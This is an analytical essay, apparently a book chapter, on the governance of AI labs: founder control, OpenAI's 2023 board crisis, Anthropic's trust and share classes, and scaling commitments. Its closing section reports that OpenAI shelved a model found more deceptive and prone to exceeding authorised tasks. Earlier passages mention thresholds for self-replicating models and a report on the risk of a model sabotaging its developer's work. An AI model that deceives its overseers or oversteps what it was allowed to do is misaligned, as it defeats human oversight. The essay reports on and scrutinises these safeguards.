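Founders can also preserve control without changing the clause. Suppose a company gives shareholders one non-voting share for each share they own. A founder with 10 percent of the equity and 52.6 percent of the votes can then sell all her new shares, which reduces her stake to 5 percent but leaves her voting power unchanged. If she had instead reduced her stake to 5 percent by selling high-vote shares, she would have only 34.5 percent of the votes.

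Google, now Alphabet, had no sunset clause, but its founders' control would have shrunk as they sold shares and the company issued new ones. The company created a class of non-voting shares to prevent this. Shareholders sued, and a settlement in June 2013 let the plan go ahead. Facebook proposed a similar plan but withdrew it in September 2017 to settle a shareholder lawsuit. The plan would have made it easier for Mark Zuckerberg to keep control of the company, but he kept control without it.

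Non-voting shares can also defeat a badly worded dilution clause. The Trade Desk's clause counted only Class A and Class B shares, so the company could have delayed the 10 percent trigger by paying staff in a new class of non-voting shares. A clause that counted every share, voting or not, would be harder to get around.

Berger and colleagues propose that the charter should state at the IPO how the founder can obtain an extension, including who must approve it and perhaps what results the company must achieve first. Investors would then know what they were buying, and founders who felt sure of a fair hearing might accept earlier end dates. Berger is a partner at the law firm that represented Green in the Trade Desk dispute and Alphabet over its non-voting shares. Berger and colleagues also argue that courts should not review the fairness of extensions that follow the charter, which would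 leave the charter's original wording to determine whether the founder could keep control. If the charter allowed an extension whenever the share price had done well, the founder would qualify just when she was most powerful. Requiring a vote of the unaffiliated shareholders would instead leave the decision with the people to whom she made the promise.

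## Outside bodies that can remove an AI company's leaders

A sunset clause names in advance the event that ends a founder's control. OpenAI and Anthropic have given separate bodies power over who sits on each company's board, which those bodies can use whenever they see a reason. The same people decide when to act and then do it, so nobody has to predict years ahead what might go wrong. But these bodies may have to act against executives whom the staff, investors and suppliers all want to keep.

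### How OpenAI's board fired Altman and lost

In 2023 OpenAI was a non-profit whose board controlled a for-profit subsidiary. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the subsidiary but had no say in choosing the board. At a Bloomberg conference that June, Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that people should not trust any one person with AI. He added that he had no super-voting shares and that it was important that the board could fire him.

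OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it but giving no examples (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned the same day. Investors pressed for Altman's return, and Microsoft offered jobs to him, Brockman and any colleagues who followed them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to take the Microsoft jobs unless the directors resigned and Altman came back. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who was also a director and had helped remove Altman. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had fired him left the board.

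The board's legal authority was never in serious doubt. A law firm's review later concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, and that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety, had led to the dismissal. The staff did not need to win in court, because the board could choose OpenAI's chief executive but couldn't make anyone work there, and without its researchers the company would have been worth very little.

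Employees who threaten to resign together face the same problem as the army officers in the earlier example, who would move against the president only if they put the chance of success above 75 percent. Microsoft's offer greatly reduced what an employee could lose. In the officers' example, cutting the loss from 12 to 1 would lower the threshold to 20 percent. The growing list of signatures then showed employees who had not yet signed how many others had committed. Many also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of staff shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

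Microsoft could make a believable offer because it already supplied OpenAI's computers and had a licence to much of its technology. It had no vote on the board, but it influenced the outcome more than most of the directors did.

This doesn't show that such a board always loses. The directors had not prepared a public case or secured support from the staff or Microsoft. If they had published evidence of a serious safety breach, more employees might have stayed. Altman also made concessions to return, giving up his board seat until March 2024 and accepting the outside review. But the directors had used their strongest power, and most of them lost their seats within a week.

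### What OpenAI's foundation can do now

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. OpenAI's non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 percent of the equity and controls the company.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan first, which let them bargain while OpenAI still needed something from them. In a memorandum with California, OpenAI agreed that the foundation would keep the power to appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks this protects the public better than earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mostly handing out grants.

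The memorandum also covers the non-profit's Safety and Security Committee, which can require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. If the committee does not intervene, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release.

The power to halt a release may be more useful than the power to fire a leader. The committee doesn't have to find a new chief executive, and employees are less likely to resign over a delayed product than over the loss of a leader they admire. The harm to the company is also easier to limit, since the committee can allow the release once the company fixes the problem.

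The independence of OpenAI's foundation is harder to judge. Many of its directors also sit on the commercial board, so in a dispute they would be reviewing their own decisions. But Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined that board in September 2026 and attends meetings of the commercial board as a non-voting observer.

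The foundation also has a financial reason to hesitate. If halting a release reduced OpenAI's value by $10 billion, the foundation would lose $2.6 billion it might have spent on charity. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

The restructuring did little to reduce the employee leverage that decided the 2023 dispute. OpenAI's employees can still leave together, and its competitors would gladly hire them. The memorandum did add an enforcer that doesn't depend on the staff, since California can object if OpenAI takes away the foundation's powers. But it would be much harder for California to make the foundation remove a director than to protect its right to do so.

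### A trust with a growing share of the board

Anthropic's founders expected AI to become immensely powerful, and saw that laws did not yet constrain AI companies as they do other powerful industries. They also believed that a lab had to succeed commercially to lead on safety. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman explain how the company tried to reconcile these concerns. All three advised Anthropic on the trust's design, and Berger also co-wrote the article on The Trade Desk's extension of its founder's control.

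The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees, whose main power is to elect some of Anthropic's directors. It is a purpose trust, meaning it serves a stated aim instead of particular beneficiaries. Its aim, which is also the company's, is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The company can enforce the trust agreement, as can groups of stockholders who have held large enough stakes for long enough. Morley and colleagues mention no similar right for members of the public, although the trust exists largely for their benefit.

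According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company tried to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in it. Anthropic (2026) adds that they hold no equity. Unlike OpenAI's foundation, a trustee therefore loses no money if the company delays a profitable model.

The trust gained its power in stages. At first it could elect one of five directors, and that number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money. The board later grew to seven seats. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that the trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026.

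The trust can have the right to appoint a majority of Anthropic's directors and still lack a majority on the board when a seat is vacant. In April it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. But *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that by early October one of the trust's four seats was vacant, which left three directors from the trust and three from the shareholders. Under the charter then in force, Anthropic's chief executive could break a tie.

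Anthropic chose the first trustees. The trustees now choose their own successors by majority vote, after notifying a committee of the company's board. They serve one-year terms and can renew them indefinitely. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, notes that one trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. A trustee who might want a job at the company has a reason to avoid conflict with its executives, though nothing suggests that Cuéllar had been lenient with them. Requiring trustees to wait a few years before taking such a job would reduce the problem.

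The trustees can also request information from the company, which may refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' secrets. An earlier version of the charter required five days' notice to the trust before any sale or transfer of stock carrying at least half the votes, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on LessWrong. OpenAI's board lost its fight with Altman in less than five days.

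### Five classes of stock

Anthropic gave its founders no extra votes for its first five years, but that changed as it prepared to sell shares to the public. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the aim was to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, set out five classes of stock.

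| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company of the seven founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | The trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes the trust's directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |
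| N | Mostly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

In the general vote, shareholders elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose and decide most other questions put to them. When the offering closed on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) reported that buyers had taken 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each. Those buyers together cannot outvote the founders' single share.

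Anthropic's founders keep their voting majority however much stock they sell or the company issues, unlike founders who rely on ten-vote shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, points out that they could give away 98 percent of their ordinary shares and still hold 50.1 percent of the vote. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent. They each own about 240 million Class A shares, or nearly 1.7 billion in total, so for now they control more than 50.1 percent of the vote.

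The founders' extra votes have a sunset clause. Class F ends once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days, so at least five of the seven must leave. If each founder had a 5 percent chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others, the fifth departure would come after a little over 20 years on average. With a 10 percent chance, it would come after a little over ten years, about as long as the typical fixed-date clause lasts. A quarrel could make several founders leave at once, but founders could also stay partly to keep their extra votes.

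The founders can direct the share's votes only if a majority of them agree on how to vote. Otherwise, its votes divide in the same proportions as those of Class A. This gives other shareholders more influence when the founders disagree, which is probably when outside judgement is most useful.

If Class F ends, Class A holders gain the general vote, including the power to elect three directors. The trust gains none of these votes, although its own share has no expiry date.

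### Can the trust dismiss the chief executive?

The trust cannot fire an executive directly. The trustees would have to persuade their directors to dismiss the chief executive, or replace those directors with ones who would. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that, under the filing, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) seems to overstate the trust's power in saying it can stop company decisions, unless it means through the board.

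With seven directors, a dismissal needs four votes. The trust appears to have exactly four, since the filing calls its directors a majority. But Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reports that the trust elects only three directors by itself and nominates the seventh. That director can join or be removed only with the consent of a board committee, which the founders will probably control.

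Suppose the trust wants a new chief executive and the three directors elected by the general vote do not. The trust can replace its own three directors until all of them agree with it. The seventh director then decides, and the trust can't replace that person without the committee's consent. If the seventh seat is empty, the vote is three to three and the dismissal fails.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, likewise told Ortutay that the trustees may be unable to remove a majority of directors. The founders also need the seventh director to win a divided vote. This makes the seventh director a tie-breaker acceptable to both sides, which is reasonable for a company that wants neither side to dominate. But it leaves the trust with less power than "a majority of the board" suggests.

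A sensible founder or trustee would therefore pay close attention to the choice of the seventh director, years before any dispute. The choice will look unimportant at the time, and neither side will gain much public credit for resisting a likeable candidate.

### Who can overrule the trust

The original design allowed three ways to change the trust. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the company's directors could also agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also act without the trustees' consent, which Morley and colleagues describe as a failsafe against the trustees.

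They also say that the required supermajority grows over time, partly because commitment matters more as the company's technology becomes more powerful. Few promises work this way. A fixed threshold gets easier to meet as the promiser gains supporters, as happened with Kagame in Rwanda, and raising the threshold at least works against that.

Critics wanted to know the voting thresholds. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the website AI Lab Watch, objected that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* later quoted thresholds from the charter, including 85 percent of the general vote or, alternatively, separate majorities of several classes of stock. Its author was unsure whether these were the rules Anthropic had described. The charter also seemed to let the trust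 keep its share until the trust agreed to convert it.

The account by loops similarly concludes that the charter in force just before the listing contained no way for other shareholders to override the trust. Any such power therefore had to be in the separate trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

The listing then changed who the stockholders were. If an override depends on the general vote and counts the founders' share, outside investors cannot pass one alone, because they have at most 49.9 percent. Class F would then protect the trust from outside investors, but any attempt to abolish it would need the founders' support. Under the old figure of 85 percent, the founders would still need 34.9 points beyond their 50.1, which is about 70 percent of all Class A votes, including those from their own Class A shares.

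Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Under the old threshold, that would be difficult unless founders and employees owned most of the Class A stock. His reading makes more sense if Class E gives employees a separate vote on changes to the trust, which would be a natural use for stock with votes and no economic value. Popular AI describes Class E's votes as covering "specified protections", and Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure would take substantial agreement from several parties. Both fit his reading, but neither confirms it, and the filing's cover page mentions only "certain limited matters".

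If Mowshowitz is right, the founders could not overrule the trust alone, so employees could use their votes to protect the trustees. But they could also side with the founders and help remove the trust's powers legally, without threatening to resign. At OpenAI, almost all employees sided with the chief executive. Anthropic's employees may care more about its mission, though many will also own shares that could fall sharply if the trust forced out a founder.

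Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but it still looks to him more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. Its members in late 2026 were the heads of a global health charity and a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and an astrophysicist. They probably know a good deal about running institutions, but they would need outside advice if the company's researchers disagreed about whether a model was safe.

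### The pull of money

Anthropic defends the structure by arguing that someone without a financial stake should choose many of the people who balance profit against the public interest. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the structure was among the most interesting experiments he had seen in corporate governance. He also called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

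Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, doubts that such structures change much. The report compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have different legal forms, and concludes that all three settle conflicts in favour of their financial interests. AI is so expensive to develop that each company has to keep investors willing to fund it. If that is right, a trustee's lack of shares matters less than the company's need for investment.

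Anthropic's finances partly support this argument. Zinner reports that the company has about $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026. The share sale raised about $117 billion, enough to cover the first year's payments. A long pause would be much harder to afford if customers left while payments were still due.

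Amazon owns 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4 percent, and their Class N shares give them no general vote. But Google also had another $10 billion in conditional financing available to Anthropic after the listing, and other suppliers have contractual rights over payments and late rent. Zinner cautions that there is no sign of a supplier using these rights to pressure Anthropic. Microsoft was in a similar position at OpenAI until the week in November 2023 when the board fired Sam Altman and Microsoft offered to hire him and OpenAI's staff.

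Kahn reports that some critics have the opposite worry, that the combination of founder votes and the trust will give public shareholders too little say. Both criticisms can be correct, since shareholders may be unable to remove the founders for running the company badly, and the trustees may be unable to remove them even if the company is dangerous.

### Powers without a record

Anthropic's trust has used its power to appoint directors. There is no public record of the trust removing a director against the wishes of Anthropic's executives, of its directors voting to dismiss a chief executive, or of stockholders trying to overrule the trustees. At OpenAI, the foundation has not publicly removed a director of the new company to force a change of management, and the safety committee has not publicly used its authority to halt a release.

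This silence may mean that executives changed their plans because they knew a board or committee would object, in which case the power worked unseen. It is equally possible that nobody has yet tried to stop them from doing something they badly wanted to do. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly.

Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from the trust, and the company plans to publish such a report every year. If the trustees used the commentary to criticise a particular decision, employees and investors would know the trustees' views before a crisis, whereas OpenAI's staff did not know their board's views in November 2023.

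## AI companies' commitments to stop scaling

A company that makes a scaling commitment states its reason for stopping in advance, while a trust or board that can remove the company's leaders can act whenever it sees a reason.

### The if-then form

Suppose a lab decides that a model able to guide a science graduate through making a biological weapon is safe to offer only if filters block such requests and its weights are strongly protected against theft. That ability is the capability threshold, and the lab tests each new model for it. If a model has the ability, the lab goes ahead only if the safeguards are ready and otherwise pauses.

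People who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive can still agree on what a lab should do if one does, and the lab gives up nothing until it has evidence of danger. But the commitment works only if the tests detect the danger, and a model can become dangerous between one round of tests and the next.

Anthropic's 2023 policy included a safety margin meant to keep models from reaching the danger level between tests. The company would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. It set the warning level so that a model at that level would need six times as much effective compute to reach the danger level. A model just below the warning level could therefore grow fourfold before its next test and still need 1.5 times as much effective compute to reach the danger level.

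The sixfold margin worked only if Anthropic could predict how quickly its models' abilities would grow. Reviewing its first year, the company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one field to provide that margin, and that it could not make such predictions confidently with its techniques. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, and had left basic methods for drawing out a model's full ability out of some tests. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The next version of the policy dropped the sixfold figure.

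### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which became stricter as models became more dangerous. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the central promise was that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic was therefore supposed to stop before a dangerous model existed.

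Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in some detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, intending to fill them in later. When it promised to meet those higher standards or stop scaling, it did not yet know what they would require.

The October 2024 revision kept the promise, worded in its changelog as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", but gave the company more discretion over how to apply it. Staff would now argue from all the evidence that a model was far enough from a threshold, instead of running tests fixed in advance. The original threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help became a checkpoint that led to more testing but no longer to stricter safeguards. However, the revision also added a threshold for models that significantly speed up AI research.

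Two smaller changes followed in 2025. In March Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new level by the time it had models at the level below. On 14 May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protecting a model's weights from sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the few employees able to steal a model did not much affect the risks ASL-3 was meant to address.

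That same month Anthropic applied ASL-3 for the first time. It was not certain that its models had crossed the threshold for helping people make biological weapons, but it adopted the safeguards as a precaution. They included classifiers, programs that scan requests and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic says that the policy pushed it to build better classifiers, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version.

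This is the best evidence that an if-then commitment can change what a company does. But Anthropic found that it could meet the ASL-3 standard at reasonable cost, and the safeguards were ready when it needed them, so its promise to pause was never tested.

### What replaced the pause

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging the company's work. Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy that had set the threshold.

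Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest safeguards are now among the recommendations for the industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would produce clear evidence of danger, which it could use to persuade other companies and governments to act. In biology, its models eventually passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. The company supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

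Regulation had also moved more slowly than Anthropic expected, and governments had become more interested in competing over AI. The higher levels looked impossible for one company to meet. Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting model weights, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. The company could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it concluded that this would defeat their purpose.

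Appendix A of the new policy contains what remains of the promise to stop. Its first two commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, broadly those that could dramatically speed up AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
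| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for safety | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Neither commitment to delay covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless. The first applies only if Anthropic is far enough ahead, and the second only if no rival is careless. Yet Anthropic gives this situation as its reason for rewriting the policy.

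The first commitment also gets weaker as the company keeps it. Suppose Anthropic is four months ahead and pauses while its nearest rival continues at the same speed. The lead will be gone in about four months, and the commitment lapses when the company no longer considers its lead significant, even if the model is no safer.

The new policy places one useful check on arguments about rivals. If Anthropic's decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models make the danger unavoidable, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the risk report. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. The company must also publish a comparison of its models and precautions with its competitors'.

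Most of the other new promises are goals that Anthropic grades itself on. One was to build an internal system that could find ways around the company's biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for doing so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Goals like this can clearly get work done, though this one was easier to meet because it did not require the company to hold anything back.

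### Breach, permitted amendment or honest correction?

Critics saw the new policy as a broken promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, accused Anthropic of breaking trust. People had joined the company, or defended it to others, because they believed it would stop if it had to. He was still unpersuaded that December, writing in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company and sometimes doesn't, and that its standards, even where they lead the industry, are "still woefully inadequate".

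An Anthropic employee defended the change to the policy in a post titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The policy had always said that the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, but the employee conceded that people could easily get the impression that the policy was binding.

Anthropic changed the rule rather than openly breaching it. A breach would have meant reaching a threshold without adequate safeguards and continuing to scale while the old rule was in force, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic did this. It was unsure whether its models had crossed some thresholds, but says it applied the safeguards in those cases anyway.

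The change was partly an honest correction. Between 2023 and 2026, Anthropic learned that its tests gave unclear answers, and it published this finding even though it was embarrassing. But unclear tests are a reason to write better thresholds or to pause when in doubt. They don't justify dropping the promise to pause altogether. The justification for that rests on competition, which Anthropic already knew about in 2023, since the original text allowed for it.

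The change is best described as a permitted amendment, because the company followed its own procedure, published the new text and gave its reasons. That doesn't answer the complaint about trust, however. If employees did tell people that the policy tied the company to the mast, as one critic recalled, those people relied on a stronger promise than the text contained. The company benefited from that belief while recruiting and raising money, and could easily have corrected it.

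### Redefining the research threshold

Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In one revision, it let the trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. In another, it stated explicitly that it could still pause when the policy did not require it to.

The other important changes concerned the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In February, the threshold was the ability to compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. This could have meant doubling either researchers' productivity or the rate of progress, and doubling productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

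Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) uses the rate of progress as its measure. In its example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would mean making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The company would compare the actual rate with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI.

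Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, added a second comparison, requiring progress to also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace the company had observed before AI contributed much. Suppose that progress without AI would now be 6 points a year on some index, and that the fastest earlier pace was 10. An actual pace of 14 would then cross the threshold of 12 under the April wording, but not the threshold of 20 under the July wording.

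Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect AI progress feeding on itself, and that a steady overall pace might just continue. That argument is fair, but the change also made the threshold harder to reach a week before 15 July, the date on which the company's August risk report was based. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined that report with access to internal data. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

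### The threshold is met

In November 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to disclose important risks in its prospectus. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the wording across drafts. In the first amendment, the company said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the second, filed on 10 November, it said it had determined that the threshold had been met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

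A day earlier, the company had published its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model. In it, the company said it did not think the model had met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

Courts and regulators can punish a company that misleads investors, so the prospectus may have given Anthropic a stronger reason to be candid than its own policy did. If so, the share sale briefly gave courts and regulators a way to enforce a voluntary promise, but only the part about admitting that the trigger had occurred.

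Under the 2023 design, a company that crossed a threshold had to have the matching safeguards or stop. Under version 3.4, crossing this one has milder consequences. Anthropic must obtain at least one full outside review of any risk report that covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. At this threshold, version 3.4 also calls for the company to carry out its planned security research, monitor its own AI development more closely and systematically check how its models behave.

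The first two commitments in Appendix A also become relevant, since Anthropic now expects to have a highly capable model, but neither seems to require a delay. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which would be hard to reconcile with clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. Anthropic also has not said that all its competitors have strong safeguards.

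### A delay the policy did not require

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had taken several steps to slow down on its own, while asking Congress for a law to slow the whole industry. The company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January. It planned to use the extra time to improve the models' alignment, meaning how reliably they behave as intended, and the security of their weights.

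*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) lists the other steps. Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved. It was moving more than 100 people into safety and security work, including several senior leaders of its capabilities research. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on improving future ones.

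Amodei wrote that no safety incident had prompted the six-week delay in training, and Constantin reports that the company will extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory. The delay is significant if the leading companies are only a few months apart, since six weeks would use up about half of a three-month lead.

An outsider can't easily tell how much work stopped. In the discussion under *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that employees would probably expose a fake pause. Independent evaluators who now work inside the company, with access much like an employee's, could also check, if the company lets them publish what they find.

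Investors seemed untroubled by the delay, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares jumped on the news. Share prices rise for many reasons, but this rise gives no sign that a short delay ruins a leading lab. Customers may also value a reputation for caution, which would make R in the earlier inequality larger than executives tend to assume when they argue that they can't afford to stop. A six-month pause might get a very different reception.

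For more than two years, Anthropic had a written promise to pause but never paused under it, then paused nine months after deleting it. This suggests that the willingness of a company's leaders can matter more than its policy, at least when the pause is short. But people outside the company can't rely on that willingness as they could on a written policy. Amodei hopes to formalise the new steps over time, and until he does, the people who chose them can drop them.

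His essay contains a much larger pledge in brackets. He believes that people can build AI safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Nobody outside the company can observe when this condition has been met, because it depends on what people inside the company believe. Those people have spent years and a great deal of money acting on the belief that AI can be built safely.

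### What other companies have promised

OpenAI made an unusually strong promise in its 2018 charter. If another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It says a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

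The clause in OpenAI's 2018 charter is a full promise to step aside, since OpenAI would stop competing and help a rival succeed. But OpenAI itself would have to judge that the rival was both close to success and suitably careful. In 2018 it was a small non-profit with little to lose by saying so. Saying so would be much harder for a company with investors, thousands of employees and large debts to suppliers. There is no public record of OpenAI invoking the clause.

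OpenAI's scaling commitment is in its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version requires adequate safeguards before the company releases a model with "High" capability in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. For the more dangerous "Critical" level, it also requires them during development. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

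These conditions narrow the loophole, but OpenAI decides whether they are met, and a careless competitor can now lead OpenAI to weaken its own safeguards.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, uses "critical capability levels" and early warning tests. Under the first version, if a model reached the warning level before safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or deployment, or take other measures to keep the model from crossing the critical level. The February 2025 version presents its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and states that the company's own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt them too. A September 2025 revision extended some safety reviews to models used widely inside the company, which matters because a model can speed up AI research without being released to the public.

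All three companies joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, along with 13 others. Each company promised to set thresholds beyond which it would consider the risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. The text contains no exception for cases where competitors are careless.

| Commitment | What should make the company stop | Effect of rivals' behaviour |
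|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Safeguards not ready for the next safety level | Company may amend the policy |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A highly capable model, in two situations defined by what rivals do | Decides whether the commitment applies |
| OpenAI charter, 2018 | A careful rival close to general intelligence | A rival's success is the trigger |
| OpenAI framework, April 2025 | Safeguards missing at the High or Critical level | May lower the requirements |
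| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Safeguards missing at a critical capability level | May affect whether the company adopts them |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Risks above the company's own threshold | None stated |

The Seoul promise is the strictest of the current ones as written, but each company sets its own threshold, and no one can penalise a company for setting it too high or ignoring it. Anthropic could say that version 3.4 is consistent with Seoul because the company has not yet found its own risks intolerable. Any signatory could use the same defence at almost any time.

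By early 2025, all the leading frameworks had begun to converge, or soon would, on an exception that lets a company relax its safeguards if a rival has weaker ones. If every company has this exception, one careless lab could in principle allow all the others to relax their safeguards.

### The model OpenAI held back

Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised.

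OpenAI gave up a finished product while competing closely with rivals. The public accounts don't mention a named threshold in its Preparedness Framework. The main categories in the framework's 2025 version were biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself, and deception does not fit neatly into any of them. There is also no public sign that the non-profit's safety committee ordered the halt.

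Jain referred to standards, so the decision probably wasn't improvised. Most likely, OpenAI had internal requirements for how a model should behave, and people with authority judged this one not good enough. A written standard would have given them something to point to when colleagues wanted to release the model, but the public could not have held OpenAI to a standard it had not seen.

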